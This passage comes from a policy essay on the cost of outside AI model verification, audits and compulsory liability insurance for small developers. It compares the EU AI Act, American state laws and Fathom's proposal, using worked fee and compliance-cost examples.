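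Fathom's system could help small clients if competition pushed fees down, but the market may be too small for that. Suppose a verifier has $600,000 a year in fixed costs for secure computers, insurance and paperwork. One verifier with 40 clients needs $15,000 from each to cover those costs. If five verifiers split the 40 clients equally, each needs $75,000 per client. Competition might still lower the total price by making verifiers work faster, but the same 40 clients would have to pay for five sets of secure computers.

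Scholl's prediction implies lower prices, but a small company might get a certificate that buyers find less convincing. Suppose half of all models are safe enough, and every verifier passes the safe ones. If verifiers also pass 10% of the unsafe models, a certificate raises a buyer's confidence that a model is safe enough from 50% to 91%. If they pass 60% of the unsafe models, confidence rises only to about 63%. A famous developer can offer buyers other evidence, but the ten-person company may have little besides the certificate.

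Verifiers may also go easier on large clients than on small ones. A verifier that fails a frontier developer could lose a large part of its income, compared with one modest fee for failing a small client. Small companies would be worst off if they faced honest tests and their largest competitors didn't. The ban on pay that depends on results doesn't prevent this, because a disappointed client can still choose another verifier next year.

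Scholl thinks that assigning verifiers at random would remove their incentive to please clients, but would also destroy the competition meant to improve them. That seems too pessimistic, because the state could assign more work to verifiers whose findings were confirmed when someone else repeated the test, so they would still have to compete on accuracy. It could also require every verifier to accept the clients assigned to it at a published fee based on revenue. A small developer would then have a verifier and a price it could plan for, which neither Fathom's proposal nor the California law guarantees.

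The essay in AI Frontiers favors compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Insurers would therefore have good reason to test models carefully. But they might also refuse to cover a company with no track record, or charge it a very high premium, and if insurance is compulsory, a company without it can't release its model.

### Protecting incumbents, or neglecting everyone else

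Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects the companies that ask for it. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's proposals, says such rules shield the leading companies from competition. It adds that most people qualified to audit frontier models work for those companies or for organisations they fund.

The economic part of this argument is sound where small companies have the same duties as large ones. The $192,000 of outside testing for the 60-person company would cost nearly 2% of turnover if turnover were $10 million, but only 0.002% if it were $10 billion. The expected eight-week wait also hurts a company more if it has only one product.

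Official estimates of compliance costs exist mainly for the EU's high-risk systems. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical system worth about €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. A supporting study put the cost of a completely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, which is more than the typical system is worth. The simplified quality management that the EU extended to all independent SMEs could therefore save them far more than lower certification fees would. But these forecasts predate the Act and don't cover tests for dangerous abilities.

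The argument is much weaker against the American state laws, because their main duties cover only companies with very high revenue and smaller competitors avoid the cost. Incumbents could still benefit indirectly if customers started to expect audits from everyone or courts gave audits a lot of weight. Suppose an audit cuts a company's chance of losing a lawsuit from 5% to 4%. That is worth $2 million to a company with $200 million at stake, but only $20,000 to one with $2 million at stake. The smaller company would be better off skipping the $53,000 audit, but it would then have no report to present in court, unlike its larger competitors.

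The opposite complaint, that a company below the thresholds gets no help either, is accurate for the ten-person company. In the EU it has no duty to test its fine-tune for dangerous abilities, and the best help on offer is a place in a sandbox that may not exist until August 2027. The American laws exempt it, which saves money, but it still doesn't know whether its model is safe to publish. That uncertainty hardly matters for a harmless chatbot, but it does matter for a model with extensive knowledge of networks.

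Lawmakers could answer both complaints by deciding who gets help separately from who has duties. A developer below every threshold could have the right to a basic test without being required to take it. The free automated tests account for $6,200 in the ten-person company's budget. At that rate, paying for tests of 500 models a year would cost $3.1 million.
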